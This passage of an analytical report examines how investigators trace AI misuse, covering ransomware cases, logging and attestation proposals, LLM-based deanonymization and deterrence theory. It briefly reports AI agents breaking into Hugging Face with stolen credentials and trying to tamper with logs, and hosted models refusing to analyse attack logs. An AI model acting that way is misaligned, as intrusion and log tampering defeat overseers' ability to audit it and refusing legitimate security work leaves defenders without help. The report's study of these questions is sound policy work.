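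Investigators can name a suspect and still be unable to arrest them. By May 2024, US prosecutors had charged six alleged members of LockBit. Two were in custody, one arrested in the United States and one in Canada. The other four, including Khoroshev, were Russians at large. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. OCCRP's *US Charges LockBit Ransomware Mastermind, Offers $10M Reward* (2024) also notes that the US accused Russia of harbouring cybercriminals. Panev and Khlynovskiy could be arrested because they were in Israel and Italy.

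Naming a suspect can still restrict them. Sanctions make it illegal for many victims to pay Khoroshev, and a wanted person who travels risks arrest. FBI director Kash Patel counted 157 extraditions and 84 other transfers of custody to the United States over 21 months, though these cover fugitives of every kind. Russia occasionally prosecutes ransomware suspects itself. It convicted several REvil members, and in 2024 it charged Mikhail Matveev, one of the six LockBit defendants.

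Ransomware groups often return after police seize their servers. Krebs on Security reported that LockBit was regrouping within a week of the February 2024 operation, although Sellinger said its attacks had fallen sharply by May. Other groups drop a name that has attracted too much attention. DarkSide announced its "retirement" soon after the Colonial attack, citing its earnings and pressure from US law enforcement, according to Kramer Levin's *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*. BlackMatter appeared that summer with similar code, and BlackCat followed. In 2022 the FBI said many of BlackCat's developers and money launderers had links to the two earlier groups.

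Shared code alone does not prove that a new ransomware group is an old one under another name. When Hunters International appeared in 2023 with much of Hive's code, its members said they had bought it. Shared wallets and staff are better evidence of that kind of continuity.

Ransomware has not gone away. Chainalysis estimated payments at $1.25 billion in 2023, about $890 million in 2024 and about $820 million in 2025, the latest full year. The number of attacks that gangs claimed on their websites rose by about 50 per cent in 2025.

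Both series are uncertain. The payment totals count only payments to addresses that analysts have recognised. The company first put the 2024 total at about $814 million, and its later revision of that figure was as large as the fall it then reported for 2025. The attack counts rely on what criminals claim. Together, the two series suggest that fewer victims are paying, which would leave investigators with fewer ransoms to trace, though they would still have the ransom notes and negotiations.

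### What carries over to misuse of AI

An extortionist who uses AI leaves most of this evidence, whichever model they use. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacker had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. If the hacker had used an open-weight model, the victims would still have had ransom notes, contact details and payment addresses. PromptLock, the New York University prototype, wrote new scripts for each victim, but a criminal using it would still have had to tell victims where to send the ransom.

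The payment trail leads to whoever collected or moved the money. That person may not have run the model, and payment records don't show whether a model was used. This matters little for extortion, because the demand is a crime regardless of how the attacker wrote the software. If the charge depends on how somebody used the model, investigators still need the suspect's computer, as in the Anderegg case.

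Businesses that sell the means to misuse AI, such as resellers of stolen access to models, resemble ransomware suppliers. They need customers, payments and a name that buyers recognise, so they are likely to have records that police can seize, as LockBit and the drug markets behind Operation TorNado did.

| Misuse | Payment to follow | Contact with a victim or buyer | Public claim or audience |
|---|---|---|---|
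| Extortion with stolen or locked data | Yes, if the victim pays | Yes | Often |
| Fraudulent messages | Yes, if the fraud succeeds | Yes | No |
| Selling abusive images | Yes | Yes, with buyers | Among buyers |
| Propaganda | Perhaps, from a sponsor | No | Yes |
| Spying | Seldom | No | No |
| Making abusive images to keep | No | No | No |
| Getting advice for a later attack | No | No | Only if the attack takes place |

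The uses near the bottom of the table leave less evidence. A propagandist has to publish, so investigators can study the websites and accounts, as Anthropic did with the French network of false newsrooms. Someone who uses a model at home to make images or plan an attack deals with nobody else, so police have no demand, payment or boast to work from.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face also belongs near the bottom. OpenAI's agents asked for no money, and nobody claimed the attack. If a criminal had done the same with an open-weight model, out of curiosity or to sell the data privately later, there would have been nobody to negotiate with and no ransom for the FBI to trace. Investigators might have gotten a new lead only when somebody offered the data for sale or used one of the stolen passwords.

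## Proposals to keep records, and what they cost in privacy

Extortionists have to create ransom notes and payment records to collect money, but a record of who asked an AI model for what exists only if somebody decides to keep it. Several proposals would create such records in advance, a practice known as forensic readiness.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI while people are using it, from logging each customer's requests to suspending an account. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already runs the necessary technology. A second person re-rated seven of the 20, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

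Because a commercial basis is a low bar, Ansari also asks how well each mechanism would work against people with different roles and resources. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources. Against a state that runs models on its own servers, 17 are inadequate and three offer partial protection: hardware attestation, signed records of what agents do, and limits on the number of requests.

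Most of the mechanisms need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Ansari based the ratings on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and treats home computers as a gap in coverage because no shared system can monitor a model on someone's own machine. The mechanisms also miss distributed networks. One called "distributed-inference monitoring" is rated as available, but it records which of a provider's own regions handled a request, so it doesn't help with a volunteer network such as Petals.

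### Identity checks on computing customers

If cloud companies checked their customers' identities, as banks do, they would have a verified name for every account. This would help most when someone rents a server to run an open-weight model, since the hosting company may be the only business that has dealt with them.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* adds that it would also have required them to report foreign customers' training of large models that could help with malicious hacking. The proposal rested on two executive orders, one of which the government has since revoked. It was still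 a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

One rule did take effect, on 19 November 2026, but its purpose is to stop customers from avoiding chip export controls by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

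Data centres will therefore have to find out who owns their largest customers. The rule would not identify a fraudster who rents a single chip, because that is far below the threshold and because the rule concerns where a company is headquartered, not who is using the chips. The EU's AI Act does not require general identity checks on computing customers either.

A verified name can also belong to someone other than the person using the account, as with AudiA6's exchange accounts, and it may make investigators more confident in accusing someone whose identity was stolen.

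### Identifiers for AI agents

An agent could carry a credential showing which company runs it and, ideally, which person it acts for. If OpenAI's agents had shown one in July, Hugging Face would have known which company to contact. But the agents were using stolen credentials to get in, so they might not have shown their own.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) write in *HANSARD* that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to a human. They add that MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, has no built-in audit function, and that A2A, which lets agents communicate with each other, has only an identifier for linking related messages.

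Signatures come closest to what investigators would need. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning, and Google also signs requests to use tools, so each company can later check that nobody has altered them. Ansari considers this the most robust of the 20 mechanisms. In its current form, however, it lets the provider recognise its own model's work, but a victim cannot use it to find out whose agent broke in.

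*Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by the privacy technology non-profit OpenMined, suggests how identification could benefit the person being identified. Hosted models had refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs. OpenMined argues that Hugging Face could have sent the provider verifiable claims about who was asking and why, and where the logs came from, and that the provider could then have made a narrow exception.

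Criminals would not volunteer such claims, so identifiers would affect them only if websites and AI companies refused or restricted agents without one. This would also shut out harmless people who wanted to stay anonymous.

### Logs outside the suspects' control

Sardianos and colleagues point out that when AI agents cause harm, "the record is produced by the suspects". This happened in July, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs. Their proposed design, HANSARD, puts independent recorders at five points: where an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task.

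Each recorder numbers its entries and adds to each one a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone alters entry 41, its code no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. If someone deletes entry 41, the numbering jumps from 40 to 42. The recorders also repeatedly publish a code that summarises the whole log, so the owner cannot later rewrite all of it undetected.

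The published codes reveal nothing readable, and an organisation would disclose the contents only under legal process. It could keep the codes for years at little cost and delete the contents much sooner. If a copy of a deleted entry later turned up elsewhere, the code could still show that the copy was genuine.

HANSARD also limits what investigators may conclude. A sealed log from one recorder supports only a description of what happened. To claim that an agent caused the harm, investigators must replay the events without that agent and see whether the harm still occurs. They may name a company or person only if independent recorders in separate organisations support the finding. The July identification had some of this corroboration, because OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records agreed.

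Replays can mislead when several agents could have done the same thing, since removing any one of them changes nothing. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect attribution laundering, and propose a measure of it:

ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A)

Here v is how much the probability of harm falls when investigators remove some agents from the replay, A is the whole set of agents, and the sum is of the effects of removing each agent alone. Suppose three agents could each have stolen a file. Removing any one has no effect, removing all three prevents the theft, and ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If the theft instead needed three steps and each agent did one, removing any of them would prevent it, and ρ = (1 − 3) / 1 = −2. A value near 1 suggests that responsibility lies with whoever put the group together, but a company that runs spare agents for reliability would get the same result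 as one trying to hide.

Nobody has built HANSARD, and its cost at full scale is unknown. Its recorders would miss any activity that bypasses them, and replays may be impossible if a hosted model has changed since the incident. The design suits a company that wants to know what its own agents did, as OpenAI wanted to in July, but a criminal would not install the recorders.

### Attestation by hardware

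Some chips have the kind of sealed area that PlanetServe's optional mode uses to hide prompts from a machine's owner. The chip measures the software loaded there and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer can confirm is genuine. An outsider can then check which program, and potentially which model, was running. Google Cloud sells machines that can do this, but none of the four providers offers it for individual answers from its models.

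Attestation identifies the model rather than the sender. It could show whether a provider ran the model it claimed to run or a modified copy.

Ansari writes that two related ideas need more research. Certificates for each output would tie an answer to its prompt and model. Zero-knowledge proofs would show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the prompt or the model's weights.

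### Incident reports under the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), providers normally have 15 days to report, ten if someone has died, and two for some of the gravest incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They may not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the causes until they have told the authorities. This rule would help in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, where the provider had already updated the model.

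Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to yet because the rules that define high-risk systems are not in force. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, those rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to keep such systems' logs for at least six months is postponed to the same dates. Final guidance on Article 73 had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) was written. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warns that authorities will struggle to apply the threshold for a "serious" incident uniformly.

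The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) does not cover the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under separate rules. Under both sets of rules, a provider can report an incident only after learning of it, and the report need not identify a user.

The table compares the five proposals for cases where the user connects through Tor, sends requests to a volunteer network, or runs an open-weight model at home.

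| Proposal | Record and holder | Tor | Volunteer network | Model at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Customer's name, held by the computing company | Survives, unless the identity is false | Lost, unless the network checks its members | Lost |
| Agent identifier | Operator's name, held by the issuer and the sites visited | Survives if the agent shows it | Survives if the agent shows it | Survives if the agent shows it |
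| Tamper-resistant log | Agents' actions, held by whoever deploys them | Survives, but may identify only an account | Only on machines that install it | Lost, unless the user installs it |
| Hardware attestation | Which model ran, held by whoever asks for the proof | Survives, but does not identify the user | Only on machines with suitable chips | Lost, unless the user opts in |
| Incident report | Account of the harm, held by the authorities | Survives if the provider notices | Usually no provider to report | No report |

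### The case against keeping more records

A company has to record a request before anyone knows whether it will matter, so a system that records criminals also records everyone else. A patient may ask about an illness they have not told their family about, a journalist may ask for help with a leaked document, and a dissident may draft a leaflet that is illegal where they live. Some will not make these requests if they know that a verified name is attached to each one.

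Ansari accepts that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. This weakens the comparison with banks, because an AI provider's records can show what a customer was thinking about, while a bank's records show whom the customer paid.

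Stored prompts are also worth stealing. Criminals' own records have leaked, including LockBit's database and the prompt logs that Talos read, and legitimate companies also fail to secure theirs. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database containing users' chat histories open to the internet.

Records are also used in ways that nobody planned. In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had to keep saving new logs until September, and most of the users affected had nothing to do with the dispute.

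Some services avoid these problems by keeping no readable records. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute system, which handles some iPhone users' AI requests, so that Apple cannot read the requests and does not keep them after answering. A law requiring readable logs would force companies to abandon such designs. Offenders could still switch to an open-weight model, and the patient and the journalist would lose their protection.

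This argument applies best to careful offenders, and many are not careful. The Iranian propagandists, for example, could have used an open-weight model but used Claude. With more records, hosted services would probably catch more people like them. Nobody has measured how many offenders would move to other models if logging increased, so it is hard to say how much privacy users would lose for each extra offender identified.

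### Preservation orders and sealed records

Under the US Stored Communications Act, investigators can require a provider to preserve the records it already holds on an account while they seek a warrant or other order. The requirement lasts 90 days and can be renewed once. Investigators can use it only for people they already have a reason to investigate, and it does not let them recover conversations that the provider has already deleted or never stored.

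Sealing records would let organisations keep them longer with less exposure. In HANSARD, the organisation still holds the contents and could read them. A provider could go further by encrypting each entry and splitting the key with a court, so that neither could decrypt an entry alone. A thief who copied the log could not read it.

Sealing works well when police have already identified an account and want to know what its owner did, but a reverse search like the one in the Maine case would require the provider to unseal everyone's conversations. The canary protocol has the same problem because it also requires the provider to search the text. A provider could keep a searchable code for each prompt, but anyone with access to the codes could test whether someone had asked a particular question.

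A court is also only as trustworthy as the government behind it. Dissidents need protection from court orders in countries that prosecute them. A provider can refuse to operate in such a country or keep the keys elsewhere, but once the records exist, it may be pressured to open them.

### Naming people from their public posts

Investigators can sometimes trace someone without the provider's records by comparing what people write, as Krebs did in the Mirai case. Language models can now do this quickly and cheaply. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages.

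The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly, or 67 per cent of the total (its recall), and 25 wrongly, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were right (its precision). It gave no name for the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

The researchers also tried the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published with scientists' identities removed. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, it appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though they had to judge the matches by hand.

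In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for their owners. With the system set so that 99 per cent of its matches were right, it found the correct account for 45 per cent of the profiles. A method adapted from earlier research, which compared lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, did so for 0.1 per cent. People who reveal more are easier to find. The researchers also matched Reddit users across two sets of posts by the films they discussed. With 90 per cent of matches right, they identified 3 per cent of people who had discussed one film in both sets and 48 per cent of those who had discussed ten or more in both.

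This helps investigators even when the offender used Tor, a volunteer network or a model at home, but only if the offender also wrote about themselves somewhere under a pseudonym. It would also help a government find an anonymous critic, and Lermen and colleagues warn of the danger to dissidents, journalists and activists. They doubt that AI companies can block it, because it consists of ordinary tasks such as summarising, searching and ranking.

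Real investigations would probably produce more false accusations than the 90 per cent figure suggests. The people in the Hacker News test had not been hiding, and every one of them had a LinkedIn page to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens when some people cannot be found:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner can be found, T and F are the shares of those accounts for which the system names the right and the wrong person, and N is the share of the other accounts for which it names anyone. In the Hacker News test, T was 67 per cent and F about 7 per cent. The test did not measure N. If N is also 7 per cent, and police ran the system on 1,000 accounts of which only 100 had owners who could be found, they would get about 67 correct names and 70 wrong ones.

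A stricter setting can reduce the errors, but it also identifies fewer people. In a separate test on Reddit profiles, Lermen and colleagues estimated that a system could keep 90 per cent precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but would then find about 9 per cent of the people who could be found. To choose the right setting, police would need to know roughly how many owners could be found, and they usually would not.

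The figures are also easy to misread. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Large Language Models Enable Mass Online Deanonymization, Threatening User Privacy* reports "up to 90% accuracy", although the agent failed to name a third of the people in the main test. An officer who took this to mean that any name was 90 per cent likely to be right could be badly wrong.

Checking a name against the suspect's biography would catch few of these mistakes. The agent picks people because their job, city and interests fit the posts, so an innocent person it names will fit them too. Police would need independent evidence, as they would with a traffic match.

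## What weak tracing does to deterrence

People who think the police will catch them may decide not to offend, so good tracing can prevent harm as well as explain it. This is called deterrence by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it less likely to succeed, for example because a model refuses to help with it. When offenders become harder to trace, the threat of punishment weakens and prevention depends more on denial.

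### What an offence costs on average

The theory that punishment deters crime dates from the late 1700s and attracted new attention in the 1960s, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's *Deterrence Theory in Criminal Justice Policy*. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh what an offence would bring them against what it would cost them on average. In its simplest form:

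expected cost = probability of punishment × severity of punishment

For misuse of AI, it helps to split the probability into three parts:

probability of punishment = N × L × R

Here N is the chance that somebody notices the harm, L is the chance that investigators then link it to a person, and R is the chance that police can reach that person.

Suppose that somebody notices 50 per cent of offences (N), police identify the offender in 20 per cent of those cases (L), and they can arrest 50 per cent of the people they identify (R). The probability of punishment is then 5 per cent, so a ten-year sentence means an expected half a year in prison. If offenders switch to methods that reduce L to 4 per cent, the probability falls to 1 per cent and the expected prison time to about five weeks. Lawmakers would have to raise the sentence to 50 years to bring the expected time back to half a year. With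 L at 4 per cent, even if somebody noticed every offence and police could arrest everyone they identified, the probability of punishment would be only 4 per cent, still below the original 5 per cent.

Nobody has measured these chances for AI misuse, but the weakest one differs from case to case. When somebody makes illegal images at home and keeps them, it is the chance that anyone notices (N). For the Russian ransomware suspects whom US prosecutors have named but cannot extradite, it is the chance of punishment once a suspect is identified (R). Relays, volunteer networks and open-weight models mainly reduce the chance of linking the misuse to a person (L).

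A lower expected punishment changes only some people's behaviour. In the example, people who would accept at most five weeks of expected prison time for the offence are still deterred, and people who would accept more than half a year were already offending. Only those in between start offending, and their number could be large or small.

### Why longer sentences do not make up the difference

The certainty of being caught is a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment, according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US National Institute of Justice research summary that draws on the work of criminologist Daniel Nagin. This research does not support Becker's formula, in which doubling the sentence has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment.

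*Deterrence* (Nagin 2013) reviews studies of policing and punishment. Studies of changes in police presence consistently found that adding police or deploying them better deterred crime, while studies of lengthening already long prison sentences found a modest effect at most. The fivefold increase in the example would also lengthen an already long sentence, so it would probably restore little of the lost deterrence.

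One explanation is that getting caught has consequences that don't depend on the sentence. A later chapter by Nagin, also called *Deterrence*, gives the example of censure by other people. Someone whose family learns that they made abusive images suffers for it whether the sentence is two years or twenty. An offender whom nobody identifies avoids both the censure and prison.

Researchers are less sure how much the speed of punishment affects deterrence. Tyler (2025) ranks it second, after likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin's chapter points out that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because a person could rationally want to get a prison sentence over with.

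Most of this research concerns ordinary crime and policing, and it may not apply exactly to online offenders. Deterrence also depends on what offenders believe. Someone who wrongly thinks that Tor makes them untraceable will act as if they had no chance of being caught, while someone who overestimates the police may hold back even though nobody could have found them.

### When investigators may blame the wrong person

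Becker's formula includes only the chance of punishing the guilty person. Scholars of cyber conflict have also considered cases where a government has a suspect but may be wrong. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree that depends partly on how much time and effort a government is willing to spend. On this view, weak tracing weakens deterrence without removing it, because a less confident government may respond with a protest or sanctions instead of something harsher.

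Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that attackers are easier to identify when the stakes are high. A serious attack on a well-defended target takes more planning and gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake, and the victim has more reason to pay for a long investigation. If so, anonymity would mostly protect people who cause small harms. The LockBit and Colonial Pipeline cases fit this argument, since police spent years investigating LockBit and recovered most of Colonial's ransom within a month.

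AI could weaken Lindsay's argument that serious attacks are easier to trace because they involve many people who might talk or make mistakes. If a model lets one person do work that used to take a team, a serious attack no longer requires many people. Lindsay's other point, that serious attacks get more money for investigation, still holds, but a large budget can't recover a prompt that nobody stored.

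Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a mathematical model of the problem. It has several possible attackers and one defender:

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity, and decides whether to attack.
2. The defender sees either nothing unusual or some evidence, which may point to the wrong attacker or be a false alarm.
3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

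The defender gains from punishing the right attacker and loses from punishing the wrong one. If the gain is a third of the loss, the defender retaliates only when more than 75 per cent sure. An attacker compares the benefit of attacking with how much an attack would raise their own risk of retaliation:

added risk = Σ (chance of evidence s after an attack − chance of s without one) × chance that s leads to retaliation

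The sum covers every kind of evidence s, so attackers have less reason to hold back if a false alarm might lead the defender to punish them anyway.

Weak tracing lets attackers hide behind each other. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. US authorities believe that Russian military hackers used North Korean network addresses in their attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, when North Korea was already an obvious suspect.

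Baliga and colleagues also found that better information does not always strengthen deterrence. The effect depends on the exact conditions, and the finding does not mean that detecting more attacks is harmful whenever investigators can't identify the attackers.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on the number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Detects more attacks, with evidence that never leads to punishing somebody else | Never rises |
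| Detects more attacks, while the evidence about who did it is as good as before | Never rises |
| Gets fewer false alarms | Never rises |
| Stops detecting attacks that it could not pin on the right attacker firmly enough to act | Never rises |
| Detects more attacks, but the new ones look like somebody else's | Can rise |
| Gets sharper evidence about attacks that it already punishes | Can rise |

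Better detection without better attribution strengthens deterrence if the newly detected attacks are no harder to attribute than those already being detected, but it can weaken deterrence if they are harder to attribute and look like another attacker's work.

Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. At first, Iran detects two thirds of each country's attacks. When it detects an Israeli attack, the evidence always points to Israel, but when it detects a Saudi attack, the evidence also points to Israel half the time. Evidence pointing to Israel is therefore right 76 per cent of the time, and evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always right. Iran needs 75 per cent confidence to act, so it acts on both.

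Then Iran begins to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. The effects spread in three steps:

1. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is now right only 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops acting on it.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks whenever it can. More of the evidence pointing to Israel now comes from Saudi attacks, and it is right only 62 per cent of the time.
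3. Iran stops acting on that evidence too, and Israel attacks whenever it can.

Iran now detects every Israeli attack and punishes nobody.

Misuse of hosted models through stolen API keys could have a similar effect. If a provider became much better at detecting misuse, but most of the new cases came from stolen keys and looked like the work of the keys' owners, police would have to be more cautious about every account holder. Guilty account holders could also more plausibly blame a thief. A provider would avoid this problem if it could also tell whether a key had been stolen or misused by its owner.

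The last row of the table has a different explanation. Suppose the United States finds a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. If an attack then comes from North Korean servers without that code, US officials may doubt that North Korea was responsible, although they would have retaliated before the code was found. With the paper's numbers, the attacker attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter. Signatures on AI agents could raise the same doubt, because investigators who expected a signature might wrongly clear a company whose agent lacked one.

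These results are theoretical, and they assume that attackers know roughly what the defender can detect and that the defender decides how to respond only after each attack. A defender who can commit to a policy in advance deters more attacks, though the best policy may be to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. The paper is mainly about governments, but it notes that the attackers could equally be criminal suspects and the defender a judge who wants to punish only the guilty. Criminal courts require much more than 75 per cent confidence, so a smaller amount of misleading evidence would stop them from convicting.

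Governments hold back when they are unsure who attacked them. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s in which hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software. According to the article, the US did not retaliate because the attacks were hard to attribute.

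### What happened when police closed attack-for-hire sites

The best evidence on deterring online crime comes from studies of booters, websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a fee. Customers need almost no skill, and subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. Police have closed many of these sites on known dates, so researchers can compare the number of attacks before and after.

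The FBI seized 15 booter sites in December 2018. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the effect in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using data from a major internet exchange and two internet companies. They found that attack traffic fell only temporarily and that one of the booters was soon back under a new web address.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. They seized 13 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared four sets of attack records: two from decoy machines that researchers run to record attacks, one from the security company Netscout, and one from the booters' own published counts.

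| Source | Attacks a week before December 2022 | Lowest level afterwards | Clear effect in May 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | No |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | No |
| Netscout, attack types typical of booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | No |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million | 45 million | No |

Vu and colleagues estimate that the first wave cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent, and that the effect lasted six weeks at most. These may be overestimates, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Booters report far more attacks than the decoys and Netscout do, because those two sources see only some of the attacks and booters may exaggerate.

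Over half of the sites taken down in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all those in the second wave did. But the revived sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones. Two large booters survived both waves but stayed about the same size, and the recovery in attacks after the first wave came from new, smaller booters. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never reopened, and the operators of two of them advertised their web addresses and code for sale.

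Closing a site both frightens people and takes away their means of attack, so these figures don't show how much of the effect came from fear alone. A British campaign that closed no sites gives a better idea. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people in the UK who looked for booters that such attacks were illegal. For six months, attacks on UK targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The difference disappeared soon after the advertisements ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

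Warnings may have worked because many customers did not know they were breaking the law, or had not thought about it. After the 2022 seizures, the researchers ran the page that visitors to the closed sites saw. *Taking Down Booters*, their summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that very few visitors used a VPN or other proxy and almost none used Tor. The visitors seemed to be mostly young and inexperienced. Police could probably have traced many of them, but preferred to pursue the operators.

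The British police also set up fake booter sites that showed a warning to anyone who registered. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded within days. They may have had a longer effect on trust, since customers could no longer be sure that the next booter wasn't run by the police. On one large hacking forum, Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest than five years earlier, although in a small number of posts.

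The booter trade continues, and police seized 53 more booter web addresses in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The studies suggest that police can reduce this kind of crime for weeks at a time but have to keep acting to keep it down.

For AI, the closest equivalents of booters are businesses that resell stolen access to hosted models. Police could close them, which might scare off their less careful customers. Closures would not stop someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model from using it, because that person doesn't need a supplier.

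### How few offences lead to arrest

In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), the US think tank Third Way estimated that about three in every 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI's internet crime centre led to an enforcement action such as an arrest. It thought the true share was even lower because many victims never report a crime. The estimate is old, but later cases against booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, also suggest that few offenders face enforcement. According to Krebs on Security, US prosecutors say that one booter, IPStresser, had more than two million registered users and launched 30 million attacks. Prosecutors announced charges against six people over the December 2022 booter seizures. In December 2024, police closed 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action.

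A low arrest rate per offence can still mean a substantial risk for a persistent offender. If each offence carries an independent 0.3 per cent chance of arrest, the risk of being arrested at least once is 26 per cent over 100 offences and 78 per cent over 500. The chances are probably not independent, since a careful offender stays careful, but each offence also gives investigators another opportunity to link it with the others. This helps police most against career criminals and least against someone who misuses a model once for a serious act.

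### Which offenders weak tracing affects

Becker's reasoning best fits people who offend for money, because they can compare likely profit with likely loss. When tracing weakens, they have more reason to offend. But they have to collect the money, which gives investigators a trail that doesn't depend on the AI model, so L may fall less for them than for others.

States may fear sanctions, embarrassment or retaliation, though not prison, and some have more to lose than others. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive than the United States partly because it has no large technology industry that others could attack in return. Weak tracing helps a state deny responsibility, though governments can respond on less evidence than a court would need. Naming a state or its contractors doesn't always stop them, as the continuing activity linked to Integrity Technology Group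 shows.

People who act on impulse seldom weigh the risk of being caught. The Harvard student who emailed a bomb threat to avoid an exam used Tor, but from a network that had recorded his login. Better anonymity tools would make little difference to people who don't use them. A hosted model could warn impulsive users when they ask for help, which might make more difference, as with the booter advertisements.

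The threat of punishment has the least effect on people who expect to die or be caught. A terrorist who plans to die in an attack loses nothing if police identify them the next day. The threat can still deter people who supply money or materials and intend to survive, and investigators may find those people by tracing the attacker. Some armed groups also hold back because they fear losing the support of the people they live among, rather than because they fear the police.

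The most detailed recent study of how such an attack might involve AI is the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard researchers and others published in October 2026. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. It counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and one of its authors, discusses the study in Pazzanese's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He expects that the first major event will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

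If that is right, investigators would have the least evidence about the model in the first case, but tracing would come too late in both. The study's attention to developers and distributors therefore makes sense, since they can act before the attack.

### Making the act less likely to succeed

Denial works on people whom punishment does not deter. If better safeguards cut an attack's chance of success from 50 to 25 per cent, its expected benefit halves for a fraudster, a spy and a suicide attacker alike. The safeguards also halve the expected harm from those who go ahead anyway. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often groups try, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. Fear of punishment reduces only the first, while denial can reduce all three.

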